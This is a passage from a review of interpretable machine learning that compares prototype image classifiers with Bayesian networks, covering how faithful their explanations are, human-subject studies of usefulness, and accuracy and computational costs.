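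Someone has to design such noise, and Hoffmann and colleagues don't find the result very surprising, since neural networks in general are vulnerable to it. Their other experiment is closer to what might happen by accident. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as if the images had come from two different sources. After training, they compared compressed and original versions of test photographs from those species. The two versions looked almost the same to a person, but the similarity to the best-matching prototype was much lower for the original.

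The network had therefore learned to use traces of the compression, but its explanation showed only a matching part of a bird. The similarity score accurately reported what the network had calculated, yet a viewer would have misunderstood it. In a hospital, for instance, the network might recognize a particular scanner while the explanation appears to show a feature of a disease. People may not notice a mistake in a medical image, even though they can often spot one in a picture of a bird.

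Hoffmann and colleagues found that training ProtoPNet on altered images, including images with deliberately misleading noise, makes it more robust but less accurate. The claim about similarity then holds better, but only for the kinds of alteration that developers included in training.

### Birds that look like cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained ProtoViT on birds, replaced each stored prototype with the closest match they could find in photographs of cars, and then readjusted the weights in the last layer. They repeated this with photographs of bird species that were not among the 200 in the test.

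| Backbone | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The best of these networks classified birds using car prototypes with about 85% accuracy, only 1.5 points lower than with bird prototypes. In one explanation, the strongest evidence for a least auklet, a small seabird, was that its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Another prototype seemed to match black wings with black car doors.

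High accuracy is no evidence that a prototype network's comparisons make sense to a person. The likely reason is that each prototype works as a point of reference in latent space. With enough of these points, the final weights can turn an input's similarities to them into a correct answer, whatever the prototype pictures show.

An ordinary ProtoViT takes its prototypes from the right species, so this experiment doesn't show that the prototypes are meaningless. It required full access to the network, and a user would notice prototypes of cars. But a user probably wouldn't notice prototypes from the wrong species of bird, which worked about as well. Baniecki and Biecek point out that people tend to find a resemblance when they expect one. Even the idea that black wings match black car doors is a guess about what the network has learned. Baniecki and Biecek also showed that someone who controls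 the training of a prototype network can make it change its answer while its explanation hides the cause.

They conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable", and no more trustworthy than black boxes. This seems right about similarity, which nobody can judge just by looking at the pictures, but too strong for the whole explanation. A user can still check the sum, and isolated parts can make the region reliable.

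### Describing the similarity in words

A possible remedy is to say what the similarity consists of. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, do this by altering one property of an image at a time. Their program can shift the colors, make them paler, reduce the contrast, smooth away the texture or distort shapes with a wave pattern. The importance of a property is the amount by which the similarity falls:

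importance = similarity of the original image − similarity of the altered image

Suppose a patch has a similarity of 5.0 to a prototype, and this drops to 2.0 when the colors shift but only to 4.8 when the contrast is reduced. Color then has an importance of 3.0 and contrast 0.2. To describe a prototype in general, the program averages these differences over all training images, giving more weight to images that match the prototype well. Without this weighting, images that lack the relevant part would make every property seem unimportant.

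One prototype shows part of a spotted catbird, which is green, but the network was apparently responding to the dotted pattern. It gave a high similarity between the prototype and a patch of a different color from another species, and the method shows that texture, contrast and shape mattered and color didn't. A person looking at the prototype would probably assume that the network was detecting green feathers.

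These descriptions repair part of the claim about similarity, but they cover only five properties. None of the five would identify traces of JPEG compression, though smoothing the texture might affect those traces. Because the method alters the whole image, as Xu-Darme and colleagues note, it can't show where in the image the evidence comes from. It is also a post-hoc explanation, and prototype networks are promoted mainly as not needing one.

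### What the picture stands for

The projection step ensures that each ProtoPNet prototype is the vector of a real training patch. But a prototype pictured as a bird's head is only useful to a viewer if it also responds to heads in other photographs. Huang and colleagues introduced two scores that test this on photographs in which people have marked 15 parts of each bird.

For each test photograph of the prototype's species, the researchers draw a 72 × 72 pixel square around the point where the prototype responds most strongly and list the marked parts inside it. A prototype is consistent if the same part is in the square in at least 80% of these photographs. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that are consistent. The stability score is the average percentage of photographs in which the list stays the same after the researchers add random noise.

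With five backbones, ProtoPNet's consistency was between 15.1 and 31.6, so most of its prototypes did not stand for a fixed part of the bird. One prototype of the yellow-billed cuckoo responded to the head almost every time, while another responded to the wing in one photograph and to the belly or feet in others. ProtoPNet's stability was between 53.8 and 60.4.

Huang and colleagues' own network does much better. In a deep network, the early layers still keep track of where things are, and the later ones tend to lose this. Their training method compares every pair of positions in the image and penalizes the network when the later layers disagree with the early ones about how similar the two positions are. It also lets each prototype count only toward its own species. Otherwise, a prototype of a chipping sparrow's wing would have to match that wing and ignore the nearly identical wing of a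 field sparrow. With one backbone, these and some smaller changes gave the following results:

| | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0% |

Measuring and improving consistency helps support the claim about the picture, because the picture then shows the part that the prototype usually responds to. It doesn't support the claim about the region, because the consistency and stability scores depend only on where the prototype responds. A prototype can respond at the head in every photograph even when much of its response depends on other parts of the image. In Tomczyk and colleagues' tests, Zhu and colleagues' network had a consistency of 63.0 and a stability of 79.3, yet the correlation between the claimed and actual effects of its parts was only 0.23.

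A network can score high on consistency and stability without being interpretable by design. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) presents prototypes for networks already trained in the ordinary way. It reports consistency scores 3.8 to 9.4 points above those of earlier prototype networks on four backbones, with larger gains in stability on most of the backbones it lists.

A consistent prototype can still be ambiguous. Elhadri and colleagues show a ProtoPNet that distinguishes cheaper neighborhoods from more expensive ones. Its patches are so large that each contains several things, and a viewer can't tell which of them affects the classification. Showing several patches for each prototype makes it easier to see what the patches have in common, but viewers still have to work this out themselves.

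*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that prototype networks learn vectors rather than images, so people cannot verify that a prototype means what they think it means. A single picture is indeed not enough to verify this, because the patch that produced a vector doesn't show which of its features the vector records. But the objection seems too pessimistic about testing, since consistency scores and altered images provide some evidence about what a prototype responds to.

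### Correcting prototypes with human feedback

People can also help change the prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues describe one method in which people inspect a trained network and remove prototypes that depend on the background or another irrelevant feature. In another, people rate prototypes, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then use its predictions to reweight or replace prototypes, or to retrain the network.

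Both methods work poorly when a prototype mixes several concepts, because people can't judge it clearly. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) tries to solve this for PIP-Net, which illustrates each prototype with the ten training patches that match it best. The paper's method lets users split an inconsistent prototype into the concepts it contains.

Human feedback mainly corrects the claim about the picture. It may also bring the network's measure of similarity closer to a person's, but it can't establish which part of the image the evidence comes from, because people judge the prototypes by the same pictures that may be wrong. Removing every prototype that seemed to show background from Xu-Darme and colleagues' ProtoTree would have discarded more than a third of its prototypes. According to the more accurate pictures, all but one of those were responding to the bird.

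## What people can do with these explanations

An explanation can describe a network correctly without helping the person reading it, so researchers test explanations on people as well as on networks.

### Three tests of usefulness

Most of the informative studies give people one of three tasks:

- **Spotting errors.** Can people tell when the model's prediction is wrong?
- **Predicting the output.** Can people work out from the explanation what the model predicted? This is simulatability.
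- **Deciding better.** Do people get more answers right with the explanation than without it?

People who can use an explanation for one task may not be able to use it for another. For example, someone may correctly predict that a network will call a bird a woodpecker without knowing whether the bird is one. People can also make better decisions by copying an accurate model and ignoring its explanations.

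People can like an explanation, or feel that they understand it, without being able to do any of the three tasks, so neither is on the list. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked participants to rate how well they understood a method, where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". The average rating was 3.7 after participants read a description of the method, 3.8 after they used it, and 3.5 after they learned how well they had done. Several said they had expected to do better, and nobody said they had expected to do worse.

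Some recent studies still rely mainly on opinions. In *ProDG*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to produce prototypes for an already trained network. In their questionnaire, people mostly rated how similar and coherent the images looked, or chose the method they thought explained the prediction best. One question had a right answer. People had to tell apart explanations that started from the classes the network responded to most strongly and explanations that started from random classes, and they chose correctly 73% of the time on everyday photographs.

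### Spotting wrong predictions

HIVE is the largest of these studies, with 950 participants recruited online for 19 experiments. It tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that show heatmaps, Grad-CAM and BagNet. Grad-CAM is a post-hoc saliency method, and BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions of an image. Participants saw photographs of birds without the species names, so they had to rely on the explanations rather than on what they knew about birds.

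In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the species they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| | Believed when the model was right | Believed when the model was wrong | Right choice among four |
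|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

On average, participants found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. They conclude that explanations are likely to make people trust a model even when it is wrong. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, because the names were hidden and there would have been nothing else to judge. The experiment therefore shows that people often failed to recognize wrong predictions from the explanations, but not that the explanations increased their trust.

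The two prototype networks also gave different results, which the average doesn't show. People believed ProtoPNet about 20 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so its explanations contained some information about errors. For ProtoTree the difference was only 3 points, and its users judged 53.6% of predictions correctly, which is not reliably better than chance.

The last column of the table covers only photographs that the model classified correctly. When Kim and colleagues included the experiments on misclassified photographs and everyday objects, accuracy in the distinction task was about 40%. On birds that the network had misclassified, accuracy with Grad-CAM fell to 26.4%, hardly better than guessing. They didn't run this test for the prototype networks, although a user most needs help when the model is wrong.

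Grad-CAM's lead over both prototype networks in the last column is some evidence against the claim that models interpretable by design are easier to use, but the comparison isn't quite fair because each method had its own interface. People in pilot studies had found the full explanations too much, so the researchers simplified them. For ProtoPNet, they showed mainly the matching regions and left out most technical details. For ProtoTree, they showed most of the path through the tree and asked participants to make only the last two decisions.

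Participants could follow a simple decision tree, answering 86.5% of questions about one correctly. They seem to have struggled to judge whether a prototype was present in the photograph. The correlation between their similarity ratings and ProtoTree's was 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The researchers found no significant relation for ProtoPNet either. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that people and ProtoPNet can disagree about similarity in specially constructed cases. These results suggest that they often disagree on ordinary photographs too.

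Participants still wanted explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over the one they had just used. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for identifying birds, 8.2 points for an automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 points for a self-driving car. So in the most dangerous setting, they were willing to accept about 11 more errors per 100 cases to keep explanations that had often failed to reveal errors. They may have wanted explanations for other reasons, such as investigating an accident afterwards, which HIVE didn't test.

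### Predicting the model's output

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) object to several features of HIVE. HIVE asked people for fine-grained ratings, which different people may interpret differently. It also hid the similarity scores that the network uses, and it marked regions with ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can include much more than the area that matched. Davoodi and colleagues outlined the matching area instead, and tested six prototype networks on birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their relatives. Online workers had to pass a qualification test before taking part.

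The workers judged whether each prototype showed a relevant part of the animal or car, and whether it resembled the region it had matched in a new photograph. In a third experiment, they guessed which class the network had chosen. These are the results for four of the networks:

| | Prototype acceptable | Prototype and match similar | Network's choice guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
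| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |

(TesNet is a variant of ProtoPNet that trains the prototypes within a class to be unlike one another.)

The results in the middle column come from a different method and support HIVE's finding about similarity. Even for the best network, people saw a resemblance in fewer than half of the pairs. Asking whether prototypes look sensible, as in the first column, isn't enough, because people accepted nine out of ten of ProtoTree's prototypes but only about a third of its matches.

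People correctly guessed ProtoPNet's choice 96% of the time even though most of its matches made no sense to them, probably because the explanation revealed most of the answer. Workers saw the ten strongest prototypes, each with a relative confidence and its class number, and the instructions told them to look at the class numbers. If seven of the ten prototypes belonged to class 31, a worker could answer "31" without looking at the pictures. The experiment shows that people can follow the network's final sum, but it provides little evidence about whether they understand the comparisons that go into it.

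Davoodi and colleagues also left out every photograph for which the ten strongest prototypes alone would have led to a different decision. This matters most for ProtoPool, where only 12% of decisions on birds stayed the same with ten prototypes. ProtoPool shares its prototypes between classes, so workers saw up to three class numbers for each prototype and couldn't simply count them. They were about half as accurate as with ProtoPNet. Sharing prototypes therefore seems to make a single explanation harder to use.

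Results for text prototypes are weaker. In *PROTOTEX*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) built a prototype network that detects propaganda in news sentences. It explains each decision by finding the five prototypes that influenced it most and showing the training sentence closest to each. People who saw these sentences predicted the network's output correctly 50% of the time, compared with 43% for people who saw five random sentences. The first group did better when the network was right (57%) than when it was wrong (43%), so some of them may have been judging the sentence themselves and assuming the network would agree.

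The networks in all these experiments were open to the objection that their explanations were not faithful. A pilot study by Tomczyk and colleagues included one that largely escapes it: IsoPartFormer, their network with isolated parts. They gave 33 people tasks modeled on HIVE's, with four candidate species for each bird:

| | Right species chosen | Network's output predicted | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
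|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% | 2.95 | 2.32 |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% | 2.51 | 2.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% | 2.70 | 2.34 |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% | 2.40 | 2.54 |

IsoPartFormer did best on every measure, but the researchers report only one significant difference, which is with PDiscoFormer. The percentages are consistent with 99 answers per method, or three from each participant. If that is the count, IsoPartFormer's lead over ProtoViT in choosing the species comes from four answers. IsoPartFormer was much more faithful, but people did only slightly better with it, and that gain is uncertain.

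IsoPartFormer's users gave noticeably lower confidence ratings when they were wrong, which could help them decide when to look again or ask someone else. But PDiscoFormer's users were slightly more confident when they were wrong.

### Deciding better with text prototypes

Das and colleagues also asked people to judge for themselves whether a sentence contained propaganda. Unlike HIVE, this experiment included a group that got no help, so it can show whether explanations make people's judgments worse. Irrelevant examples lowered accuracy, since the group without help was right 59% of the time and people who saw five random training sentences were right only 44% of the time.

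The effect of real explanations depended on whether the network was right. For sentences it had classified correctly, people who saw both its prediction and the explanation were right 84% of the time. For sentences it had misclassified, their accuracy fell to 26%, less than half of what people achieved without help. Following a model when it is wrong is called over-trust, and it happened here even though the researchers had told everyone that the network would be wrong in half of the cases.

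People who saw the prototypes without the prediction were also misled by the network's errors, though less badly, with an accuracy of 38%. Explaining by example carries this risk because a network that wrongly detects propaganda presents real propaganda as similar cases, which may make an innocent sentence look suspicious.

Das and colleagues resampled the answers to estimate how well people would do with networks of different accuracy. People did worse with help from a network that was right half of the time than with no help. When the network was right 75% of the time, people who saw its prediction and explanation were right 67% of the time, compared with 59% on their own. They would have been right more often if they had always copied the network's prediction.

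### A clinical study with EEG readers

The most striking improvement comes from medicine. Intensive care units use electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity, to find seizures and similar patterns that can injure the brain. Few experts can read these recordings, and they often disagree. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) built a prototype network that sorts recordings into six classes: seizures, four seizure-like patterns and everything else.

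Each prototype is an entire 50-second recording. The network has 45 prototypes, 15 of which represent cases between two classes. Rudin is one of the study's senior researchers.

Eight medical professionals, none of them EEG experts, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. They had the network's help in only one of the two rounds, chosen at random. With help, they saw each recording next to a similar prototype and a bar chart of the network's probability for each class. They received no feedback on their answers.

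Readers' average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and every reader improved. With help, readers also agreed with one another more often, on 62% of recordings instead of 47%, but they took longer, about 32 seconds per recording instead of 25.

Practice can't account for all of this improvement. The study's preprint, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), lists each reader's results. The five who worked without help first were 27 points better with help, on average. The three who had help first were still 20 points better with it, even though they had already seen every recording once by the time they worked alone.

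The study has ordinary limits. Only eight of the thirteen people invited completed both stages. The researchers chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, with equal numbers from each class. In the full collection, two experts agreed on only 52% of recordings, so the test left out many of the ambiguous cases that make EEGs hard to read in practice.

### The prototype or the prediction?

A more serious problem is that the readers always saw the prototype and the bar chart together. Suppose the network classified 75 of the 100 recordings correctly. A reader who always chose the class with the tallest bar would then score 75% without looking at a prototype. The study shows that the whole system helped, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the prototypes. Measuring that would have required a third condition in which readers saw only the bar chart.

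In the preprint, one reader commented that it was "useful to have the probabilities", while another thought the AI was weakest at finding comparable recordings. All seven readers who answered a survey felt that they had become better at identifying the patterns after the stage with help, but the study didn't test whether readers had improved at working alone.

According to Medical Xpress (2024), which published Duke University's announcement, the readers also did better than people who had used a similar black-box algorithm in a previous study. This comparison doesn't replace the missing condition, because the people and the recordings may have differed between the two studies. The prototype network was also slightly more accurate than the black box whose layers it reused, so better predictions alone could explain why its users did better.

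The experiment with radiologists that Hatherley and colleagues cite did make the right comparison. Its gain of 4.7 points is much smaller than the 24 points in the EEG study, but it comes from the explanation alone, which was post-hoc.

### Reading the explanations of a Bayesian network

Bayesian networks have many explanation methods, but the studies of how people use them are smaller and ask easier questions. Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, compared ways of explaining a network about a homicide case. They chose a crime instead of a disease so that participants wouldn't need medical knowledge. Twenty people from various professions took part, of whom only three said they had basic knowledge of Bayesian networks. They saw the network itself and four explanations of it:

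- a tree of arguments for and against the conclusion
- scenarios, which are possible stories of the crime, each with the evidence that supports or weakens it
- a table with three levels of detail about how the evidence affects the conclusion
- a text that describes the most probable explanation in sentences

Participants found the scenarios and the plain network easiest to understand. Eleven thought the plain network gave the most insight, compared with four for the scenarios. The table was the most confusing, and 13 people couldn't reach any conclusion from it. Many disliked the text, which they found unnatural or too long.

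This is mildly good news for Bayesian networks, since people with almost no training preferred the graph to most of the methods for explaining it. But Butz and colleagues measured only what participants thought they understood, and didn't check whether the participants' conclusions were right. With the scenarios, 12 people reached a conclusion without any doubts, which would be a bad result if the conclusion were wrong. A coherent story can persuade people whether or not it is true. Participants also often asked what the arrows and percentages meant. The researchers acknowledge that the homicide network may have favored the scenarios because it was originally an example for that method.

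In *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013) asked which algorithm chooses the explanations that people would choose. Until then, researchers had mostly defended their algorithms by appealing to intuition, and the inventors of the Most Relevant Explanation and the causal explanation tree had different intuitions.

The experiments presented the example networks from both sides as stories about alien diseases or lake ecology. The circuit with four gates, for instance, became a fever that occurs only when two proteins are present. One disease produces both proteins, another produces the first, and two more produce the second. Participants learned how common each disease was among 1,000 aliens. In one experiment they wrote the best explanation for a fever, and in the other they rated explanations that the researchers had written.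 The researchers recruited 188 people for the first experiment and kept 109 after excluding those who didn't finish, follow the instructions or pass the attention checks.

The Most Relevant Explanation and the causal explanation tree matched people's answers better than the most probable explanation and an older, non-causal tree did. This held for both networks, both kinds of story and both experiments. People evidently want more from an explanation than a high probability, so a program that reports only the most probable explanation will often give them one they wouldn't have chosen.

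However, agreement with human judgment measures an explanation's plausibility more than its usefulness. Pacer and colleagues didn't ask anyone to treat the fever or find a mistake in the network. They also taught participants how the diseases worked, whereas in practice an arrow in the network may be missing or point the wrong way. Natural-sounding explanations from a wrong network could make its errors harder to notice.

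### How the evidence compares

There is much more and better evidence about prototype networks than about Bayesian networks. HIVE alone had several times as many participants as the two studies of Bayesian networks, and Davoodi and colleagues collected more than 5,500 comparisons of prototypes and matches. More importantly, many prototype studies set tasks with right answers, so they could show that people failed. Neither study of Bayesian networks could have shown this, because Butz and colleagues recorded impressions and Pacer and colleagues had no standard except people's own judgments.

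Researchers have tested prototype networks harder than Bayesian networks, which partly explains why the prototype results are mixed. The fewer failures reported for Bayesian networks therefore don't show that they are easier to use. Most participants in the prototype tests were online workers looking at birds, and specialists who know what to look for may not have the same difficulties. The EEG study comes closer to real use, but it had only eight participants.

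A fair test of either kind of model would give two groups the same predictions and show the explanations to only one of them. It would also include enough wrong predictions to show whether people trust the model too much. For a causal Bayesian network, the test should also ask people to choose an action. In the earlier hospital example, where treated patients recover less often because more of them are severely ill, researchers could give both groups the recovery rates and only one group the causal graph, then ask both whether to treat the next patient. They could repeat this with a graph that leaves out severity, to see whether people notice the omission or trust the graph anyway.

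## What the two approaches cost in accuracy and scale

A model that people can understand may make more errors than an ordinary deep network on the same task, or need more computation or data to do equally well. It may also be unable to do some tasks at all. Accuracy comparisons tend to leave out these tasks, because nobody knows how to build an understandable model to test on them.

Bayesian networks often predict as well as other methods from a small table of medical records, but they can't process photographs on their own. Prototype networks can process photographs because they contain a deep network. They are usually only a few percentage points less accurate than an ordinary deep network, but few of them work beyond specialized collections such as photographs of birds.

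### How the tables grow

Charniak's household network needs only ten numbers because no node has more than two parents. Each additional yes-or-no parent doubles the number of rows in a node's table:

| Parents | Rows in a full table | Numbers in a noisy-OR model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 |

Many symptoms have 20 or more possible causes. In a causal Bayesian network, a full probability table for a symptom with 20 yes-or-no causes has over a million rows, one for each combination of causes. No doctor could fill in that many rows, and a million patient records would provide less than one patient per row on average.

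The diagnostic network from Babylon Health avoided this problem with a noisy-OR model, in which each disease may independently trigger the symptom. The probability that a patient does not have the symptom is

(1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

with one factor for each disease the patient has. Here p₁ is the probability that the first disease triggers the symptom, and p₀ is the probability that the symptom appears for some other reason. Suppose two diseases have trigger probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and p₀ is 0.1. A patient with both diseases lacks the symptom with probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09, and so has it with probability 0.91.

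This works only if the causes act independently. In the earlier example, a fire needs both flammable material and a source of ignition. Neither can start a fire alone, so each would have a trigger probability of zero, and the formula would rule out a fire even when both are present.

For measurements such as blood pressure, a formula can replace the table. In the usual version, which Mihaljević and colleagues describe, each variable follows a bell curve whose average is a constant plus a weighted sum of the parents' values. A variable with 20 parents then needs 22 numbers: 20 weights, the constant and the spread of the curve. Because the formula assumes a bell curve, it can't represent a variable whose values form several separate clusters.

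Developers can also limit the number of parents. *Efficient Parameter Estimation for Bayesian Network Classifiers using Hierarchical Linear Smoothing* (2025) describes two common designs for networks used as classifiers. In tree-augmented Bayes, each feature's parents are the class and at most one other feature. With two classes and 30 yes-or-no features, this design requires 119 numbers, while the full joint distribution requires more than two billion. In K-dependence Bayes, each feature's parents are the class and up to K other features, and developers choose K. With K = 5, the largest table has 64 rows. A network with a higher K captures more complicated patterns, but it takes more data to estimate and is harder to read.

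### Why exact answers can take too long

Computing a probability in a Bayesian network can be slow even when the network's tables are small. The problem is NP-hard in general, so a method that was fast on every network could also be used to solve a large family of other difficult problems quickly, and such a method most likely doesn't exist.

A logic puzzle shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose there are three switches, and the puzzle is to find a setting that meets two conditions:

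- Switch a is on or switch b is on.
- Switch a is off or switch c is on.

This puzzle can be turned into a Bayesian network in which each switch has a 50% chance of being on, each condition has its own node, and a final node is "yes" when both conditions hold. Four of the eight possible settings work, so the final node is "yes" with probability 0.5. For any puzzle of this kind, the probability of "yes" is above zero exactly when a solution exists. A fast way to compute that probability would therefore solve puzzles with thousands of switches. If each condition involves at most three switches and the network combines the conditions two at a time, no node's probability table has more than eight rows.

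Most networks that people use are easier than this. How much easier depends largely on treewidth, a measure of how tangled the graph is. One standard exact method removes the variables one at a time. To remove a variable, the program merges all the tables that include it into one and then adds up the entries over its values. Some orders of removal create much larger tables than others. Treewidth is the number of variables in the largest merged table, minus one, when the program uses the best possible order. If all variables are yes-or-no, that table has

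2^(treewidth + 1)

entries.

A chain of binary variables has a treewidth of 1 however long it is, so the largest merged table has four entries. The table can be much larger when the variables form a square grid and each depends on the one above it and the one to its left. A 20 × 20 grid has only 400 variables, and no variable's own table has more than four rows, but the grid's treewidth is 20, so the largest merged table has about 2.1 million entries. For a 224 × 224 grid, the size of ProtoPNet's images, the largest merged table would have about 5 × 10⁶⁷ entries, even if every pixel were either black or white.

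Finding the best order is NP-hard, but Mihaljević and colleagues report that simple rules of thumb tend to work well. They also describe a method that answers a series of questions in about twice the time it takes to answer one.

When exact calculation takes too long, a program can estimate the answer by simulation. It generates many imaginary cases from the network, keeps those that match the evidence and counts how often the answer is "yes". This works badly for rare evidence, because if a combination of findings occurs in one patient in a million, the program has to generate about a million cases to keep one. Better methods fix the evidence in advance and weight each case by how well it fits that evidence, but approximate calculation, like exact calculation, is NP-hard in general.

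The difficulty of a calculation depends on the question as well as the network. A variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once these are known, nothing else in the network helps to predict the variable, so a program only has to multiply a few table entries for each of the variable's possible values. Classifying a patient with a complete record is therefore fast even in a large network. Calculations take longer when information is missing, which is also when a Bayesian network is most useful compared with an ordinary classifier.

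Finding the graph that scores best on the data is NP-hard, even if no node may have more than two parents. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs without loops. The number of graphs is only part of the difficulty, because a program can quickly find the best of the 100 million trees that ten variables can form. Tree-augmented Bayes takes advantage of this by linking its features in a tree. For less restricted graphs, programs usually return a good graph that may not be the best.

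### Accuracy on tables of data

Rudin's claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate is most plausible for noisy tabular data. Lerner (2023) argues in *Empowering Interpretable, Explainable Machine Learning Using Bayesian Network Classifiers* that the claim also holds for Bayesian networks. Lerner says machine learning researchers have long considered these networks suitable only for representing knowledge, and have relied on neural networks and ensembles of decision trees for accurate classification.

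Two medical comparisons support Lerner. *Comparative Performance of 3 Analytical Models in Identifying Associated Factors* used a national survey in China to identify people with both poor lung function and depression. *Bayesian networks for predicting clinical outcomes in COVID-19 patients* used hospital records. As in the study of the Epic sepsis model, the scores estimate how often a model ranks a person with the condition above a person without it:

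| | Bayesian network | Logistic regression | Combination of trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor lung function with depression | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.658 |
| Death from COVID-19 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Severe COVID-19 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The Chinese survey illustrates why a more flexible model may not help. The tree method XGBoost scored 0.844 on the training data, and the Bayesian network scored 0.749. The difference disappeared on new people, so XGBoost's advantage must have come from accidental patterns in the training data.

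The Bayesian network was also the only one of the three models whose predicted risks passed a standard calibration test on new people. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the people it assigns a 30% risk have the condition. The network's predicted risks were still too extreme. Each score in this study has a margin of error of about 0.07, so the study could have missed a real difference of several hundredths.

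The COVID-19 result favors the Bayesian network more clearly, but the researchers compared it with weaker models. These were logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine. They didn't include any neural network or boosted trees like XGBoost, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

Neural networks have recently become much better at this kind of data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) tested TabPFN-3, a neural network trained in advance on many other tables. CatBoost, which also uses boosted trees, was the strongest conventional method in the comparison. TabPFN-3 did better than CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting whether borrowers would default, and on 6 of 7 for predicting how much lenders would lose.

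This is some evidence against Rudin, who uses credit as an example of data too noisy to reward complex models. A method that wins on nearly every dataset is probably finding something real that CatBoost misses. But we can't tell from the number of wins whether the gain is large enough to matter to a lender. Mihaljević and colleagues also warn that wrong labels and unrepresentative samples can outweigh small advantages once a model is in use.

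We can't combine these studies into a ranking, because a Bayesian network that matches XGBoost on a Chinese health survey might not match CatBoost, let alone TabPFN-3, on loan data. Bayesian networks also lack standard tests. *Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports finding no fully reproducible benchmark for them and introduces one. The benchmark uses artificial networks with known true probabilities, including some that the usual bell-curve formula can't represent.

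### Pixels and words

The columns in a table of patients already have names, such as "age" and "blood pressure". A color photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, none of which has a fixed meaning. The pixel in the middle may show a beak in one photograph and a branch in the next. Someone could build a Bayesian network with a node for each pixel, but a user would learn nothing about birds from an arrow between two neighboring pixels.

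A position in a sentence has no meaning of its own, unlike the word that fills it. The probability tables in a Bayesian network over word positions would also be far too large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a table for predicting each word from just the two before it would have 2.5 billion rows, each with 50,000 probabilities.

Formally, most language models are already Bayesian networks. They estimate the probability of each word (or piece of a word) given all the earlier ones, which corresponds to a graph with an arrow from every word to every later word, and they use a neural network instead of probability tables. But a Bayesian network is informative mainly because of the arrows it leaves out, and this graph leaves out none, so it doesn't show which words matter. The neural network is also still opaque.

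A neural network can also recognize things that have names, such as a red crown or a lung lesion, which then become nodes in an ordinary Bayesian network. In *Interpretable Neural System Dynamics*, a proposal for doctoral research on freight terminals, D'Elia (2025) plans to do this in three steps. A program would first learn concepts such as a terminal's workload from raw data, then look for causal links between them, and finally derive equations for how they change. D'Elia acknowledges that how such systems learn their concepts remains opaque.

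A numerical example shows what this opacity costs. Suppose 10% of patients have a lung lesion, and a neural network reports one in 90% of X-rays with a lesion and 20% of those without. When it reports a lesion, the probability that the patient has one is

0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.33

A doctor can check this calculation but can't see why the neural network reported a lesion in this particular X-ray. The neural network might rely on the word "portable" in the image, like the one in Rudin's example. Its error rates would then change at a hospital that uses portable machines for different kinds of patients. The Bayesian network would still use the old rates, so its answer could be wrong even though the doctor could follow every step after the lesion report.

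### Prototype networks on birds and cars

Chen and colleagues compared the first ProtoPNets with ordinary networks that had the same backbones. These are the results for the 200 bird species:

| Backbone | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

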